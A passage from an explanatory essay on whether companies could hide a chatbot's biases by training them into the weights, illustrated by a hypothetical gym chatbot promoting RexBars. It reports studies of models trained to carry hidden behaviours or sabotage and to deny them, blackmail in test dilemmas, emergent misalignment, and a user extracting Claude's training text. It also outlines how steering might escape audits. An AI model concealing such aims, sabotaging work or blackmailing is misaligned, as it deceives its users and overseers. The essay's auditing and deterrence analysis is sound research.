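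The methods are still getting more direct. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI systems edited another model's weights to replace the phrase "Let's think step by step". Without the phrase, the model solved 40.8% of problems before the edit and 59.1% after it. The unedited model solved 59.0% with the phrase. In *RoDeL* (2026), Yan, Mao and colleagues trained a system on only 270 documents, then used it to distill whole documents into a small model's weights. A company could presumably do the same with a product catalogue.

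The claim that training can do what a prompt does is well supported for instructions that stay the same across conversations. It is less true of the parts of a prompt that change, which may include the date, a member's name or the week's special offer.

### Speed and precision

AI Futures Project says training often takes weeks or months. That may overstate the delay for a single instruction, given how few steps Ye and colleagues needed. But their models were small, and a company with a large chatbot would also have to test and roll out the new weights. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited the prompt in one evening but took about 24 hours just to put the old model back.

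It is also hard to train a model to behave exactly as intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional dilemmas. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they generated the sample replies with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training, a form of context distillation.

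Even then, the improvement was narrow. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced equally good test results and carried over better to other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

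How much this would hinder a company depends on what behaviour it wants to hide. The gym only needs Coach Rex to recommend RexBars when members ask about food, so narrow training would be enough. A company that wanted a chatbot to favour one political party on every subject would find this harder, and the slant might disappear whenever users raised an issue that the training examples didn't cover.

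Prompts have limits too. On 12 July 2025, a few days after Grok called itself MechaHitler, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt. In the post, which Maginative reproduces, he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and promised a better foundation model. He may have been wrong about the cause, since on the same day xAI traced the antisemitic posts to its own instructions. But his remark shows that a developer can have reasons to steer through training even if nobody outside the company reads its prompts.

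### The evidence that training leaves

Nobody can read an instruction in a model's weights, but somebody had to put it there, and that takes more paperwork than editing a prompt. To distil the RexBar line, an employee would have to write the line into the script that generates sample replies. The training file would leave out the line but contain thousands of replies praising RexBars. An investigator with a court order could ask for several kinds of record:

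- **Specs and their drafts.** Chan thinks a published spec is unlikely to disclose an objectionable aim, so internal drafts are more useful here.
- **Training examples.** Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 3,000 sample conversations or 40,000 documents to train a single behaviour into a model. A company can say that it overlooked one bad line, but it would struggle to say that about 3,000 conversations.
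- **Grading rules.** If graders had to mark replies up for mentioning RexBars, the rule would be about as explicit as a line in the prompt.
- **Messages and test results.** Somebody would have to check that the training had worked. A chart of how often Coach Rex recommended RexBars before and after would be very strong evidence of purpose.
- **Staff.** One person can edit a prompt alone, but training a commercial model usually involves several people, who can testify or report what they saw. AI Futures Project wants laws to protect and reward them, and points to a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley.

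These records have gaps. The company may have deleted the data, and the last set of training examples may not explain the model's behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec their earlier training had covered. An investigator therefore needs the training material from every stage.

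Public disclosure would reveal little of this. Chan suggests that companies could explain in general terms how the spec affects training data, or how they check that data for secret loyalties, but acknowledges that the most important details may be too commercially sensitive to publish. The claim that training leaves less evidence is therefore true for journalists and ordinary users but mostly false for a court that can demand documents and question witnesses.

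### The soul document

Outsiders can occasionally recover a training text from the model itself, as with the 14,000-token text on Claude's character mentioned earlier. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to extract its system prompt. As Willison (2026) recounts, the model's answers sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss suspected a hallucination, because earlier Claude models had invented sections of their prompts. But he regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text, apart from one missing parenthesis. The text he recovered was not part of the system prompt.

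Willison saw the text but didn't write about it until Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed it at the start of December. She added that most extracted copies were "pretty faithful to the underlying document", though not always completely accurate. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published its full constitution for Claude, which was over 35,000 tokens long. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses the constitution to train Claude, both from examples and from rewards.

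The case shows that text from training can leak, just as text in a prompt can. But this probably happened only because Anthropic had trained the model on the document itself. If the gym trained Coach Rex only on friendly chats that ended with a RexBar, the model would have no document to recite. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on descriptions of their hidden behaviour revealed it more readily than models trained on examples of it.

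Weiss's copy also needed confirmation from Anthropic, which had little reason to refuse because the document was mostly flattering and the company already planned to publish it. A company that had trained its model on something damaging would be less forthcoming. Askell said in December that Anthropic was still revising the text, so even the published constitution can't show exactly what Claude Opus 4.5 learned from.

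### Searching a model for hidden aims

When no text leaks, auditors have to work from the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit having it. An AI investigator examined each version and had up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

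The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, including under system prompts it wrote itself. The most helpful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that used only its text. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the versions that were hardest to audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current leading model would probably do better.

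The investigator's success rate depended heavily on the behaviour. It reliably found self-promotion through chat because the behaviour appeared in ordinary replies, and Coach Rex's bias towards RexBars would probably be just as visible. Another version criticised AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. The investigator detected this in 1 of 16 runs through chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. A company that steered its model only on a rarely discussed subject would be more likely to avoid detection, though it would also influence fewer people.

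Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a smaller test on five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work. They instructed a model to sabotage, collected its replies, and trained on those replies with the instructions deleted. A researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five versions correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the worst examples were hard to see among thousands of transcripts.

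This test was easier than a real investigation because the researcher knew what kind of behaviour to look for and the models had not been trained to hide it. Still, the test suggests that context distillation can give a large commercial model an aim that appears nowhere in its prompt. The sabotage also spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find.

### Trained behaviour that nobody intended

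An auditor who finds a strange behaviour in the weights still has to explain how it got there. Betley and colleagues described the best-known example of this problem in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. None of the training examples mentioned such things. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect largely disappeared.

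Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The people who trained the model wanted insecure code, but the model also acquired a hostile character they hadn't asked for. If a company did this by accident, an investigator who saw only the final model might assume someone had designed the character.

Training can also cause harm by leaving something out. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude blackmailed people in tests mainly because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. In scenarios where it could act on its own, the model therefore relied on what it had learned from the internet, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. The researchers also considered whether Anthropic had unintentionally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that this was not the main cause.

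The gym could have an innocent explanation of this kind too. Suppose it had fine-tuned Coach Rex on old chats between members and front-desk staff, who sold RexBars and recommended them. The chatbot would pick up the habit even if nobody at the gym had thought about advertising. To distinguish this from a deliberate plan, an investigator would look at how the gym chose the chats. A random sample would support the innocent explanation, while a script that selected chats mentioning RexBars would contradict it.

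### Three ways to sell RexBars

A gym that wanted to promote RexBars could also bias Coach Rex's search tool instead of the prompt or the weights. It could limit the tool to the gym's own website and a few friendly reviewers, then instruct Coach Rex to "recommend the snack with the best reviews". The table compares the three methods, using invented costs.

| | Line in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Choice of search sources |
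|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Minutes | Several days, with testing | A few hours |
| Cost | Almost nothing | About $2,050 | About $300 |
| Visible in a published prompt | Yes | No | No, unless the tool description lists the sites |
| Records at the gym | Edit history | Script, sample chats, test results | List of permitted sites, saved search results |
| Records elsewhere | Logs at the model's developer | Training file at the model's developer | Possibly contracts with reviewers |
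| What members can see | The recommendations | The recommendations | The recommendations, and any sources the replies cite |
| Time to undo | Minutes | Up to a day | Minutes |

Most of the cost of fine-tuning is staff time. If the gym uses 5,000 sample chats of 400 tokens each and the developer charges $25 per million tokens, the training costs $50. Twenty hours of staff time at $100 an hour adds $2,000.

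An outsider could detect the favouritism in all three cases by asking Coach Rex 100 times to recommend a snack. If it recommends RexBars 60 times, and the same model without the gym's changes recommends them 5 times, the gym's changes are almost certainly responsible. To find out which one, an investigator would have to undo them one at a time, by emptying the prompt, restoring the original weights and opening the search tool to the whole web. Outsiders usually can't do any of this, so they would know that the gym had biased Coach Rex but not how.

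Whether secret fine-tuning pays depends less on its price than on the risk of exposure. The gym's expected gain is

gain = *V* − *C* − *p* × *L*

where *V* is the extra profit, *C* the cost of the training, *p* the probability that the scheme becomes public and *L* the loss if it does. Suppose RexBars bring in an extra $30,000 and exposure would cost the gym $500,000 in lost members and legal bills. If *p* is 10%, the gym should expect to lose about $22,000. If *p* is 4%, it should expect to gain about $8,000. Free training would improve either figure by only $2,050, so measures that raise *p*, such as independent tests and protection for whistleblowers, would do far more to deter the gym than a higher price for fine-tuning.

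The gym would probably be more tempted to steer the chatbot through its search tool than through training, because this is cheaper and quicker and an employee could defend it as a way of keeping out unreliable websites. A rule that covered only prompts would not apply to either method. However, steering through the search tool works best where the chatbot looks things up. It would do little to give Coach Rex a particular character or make the chatbot side with the gym in an argument about cancelling a membership.

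### Has it happened yet?

There appears to be no direct public evidence that a disclosure rule has led any company to move steering from its prompt into training. Neumann et al. and AI Futures Project both present this as a risk, but neither cites a case.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. The American and European disclosure rules are recent, and the public doesn't see what companies hand over under them. Outsiders also seldom know what a secret prompt contained before a rule took effect, so they usually can't tell whether a company has removed a line.

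Anthropic was steering its models through training before it began publishing system prompts, so it isn't an example of disclosure moving steering into training. It was distilling prompts into models in 2021, and Maiya and colleagues cite a post from June 2024, two months before it began publishing prompts, in which it described training Claude's character. It also trains Claude on a constitution that Willison found to be more than ten times as long as the prompt for Opus 4.5, but it has since published that too. Musk's plan to fix Grok's politics through a new foundation model also came eleven days before the federal rules on neutral AI.

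A convincing case would need evidence of motive. Suppose the gym removed the RexBar line from the prompt a week before a publication deadline and fine-tuned Coach Rex the same week, and the chatbot still recommended RexBars with an empty prompt. The gym could still say it wanted a shorter prompt to save money, which is why Anthropic's researchers developed the method. If a manager had written "members will be able to read this soon, so train it in", the gym would find that much harder to explain.
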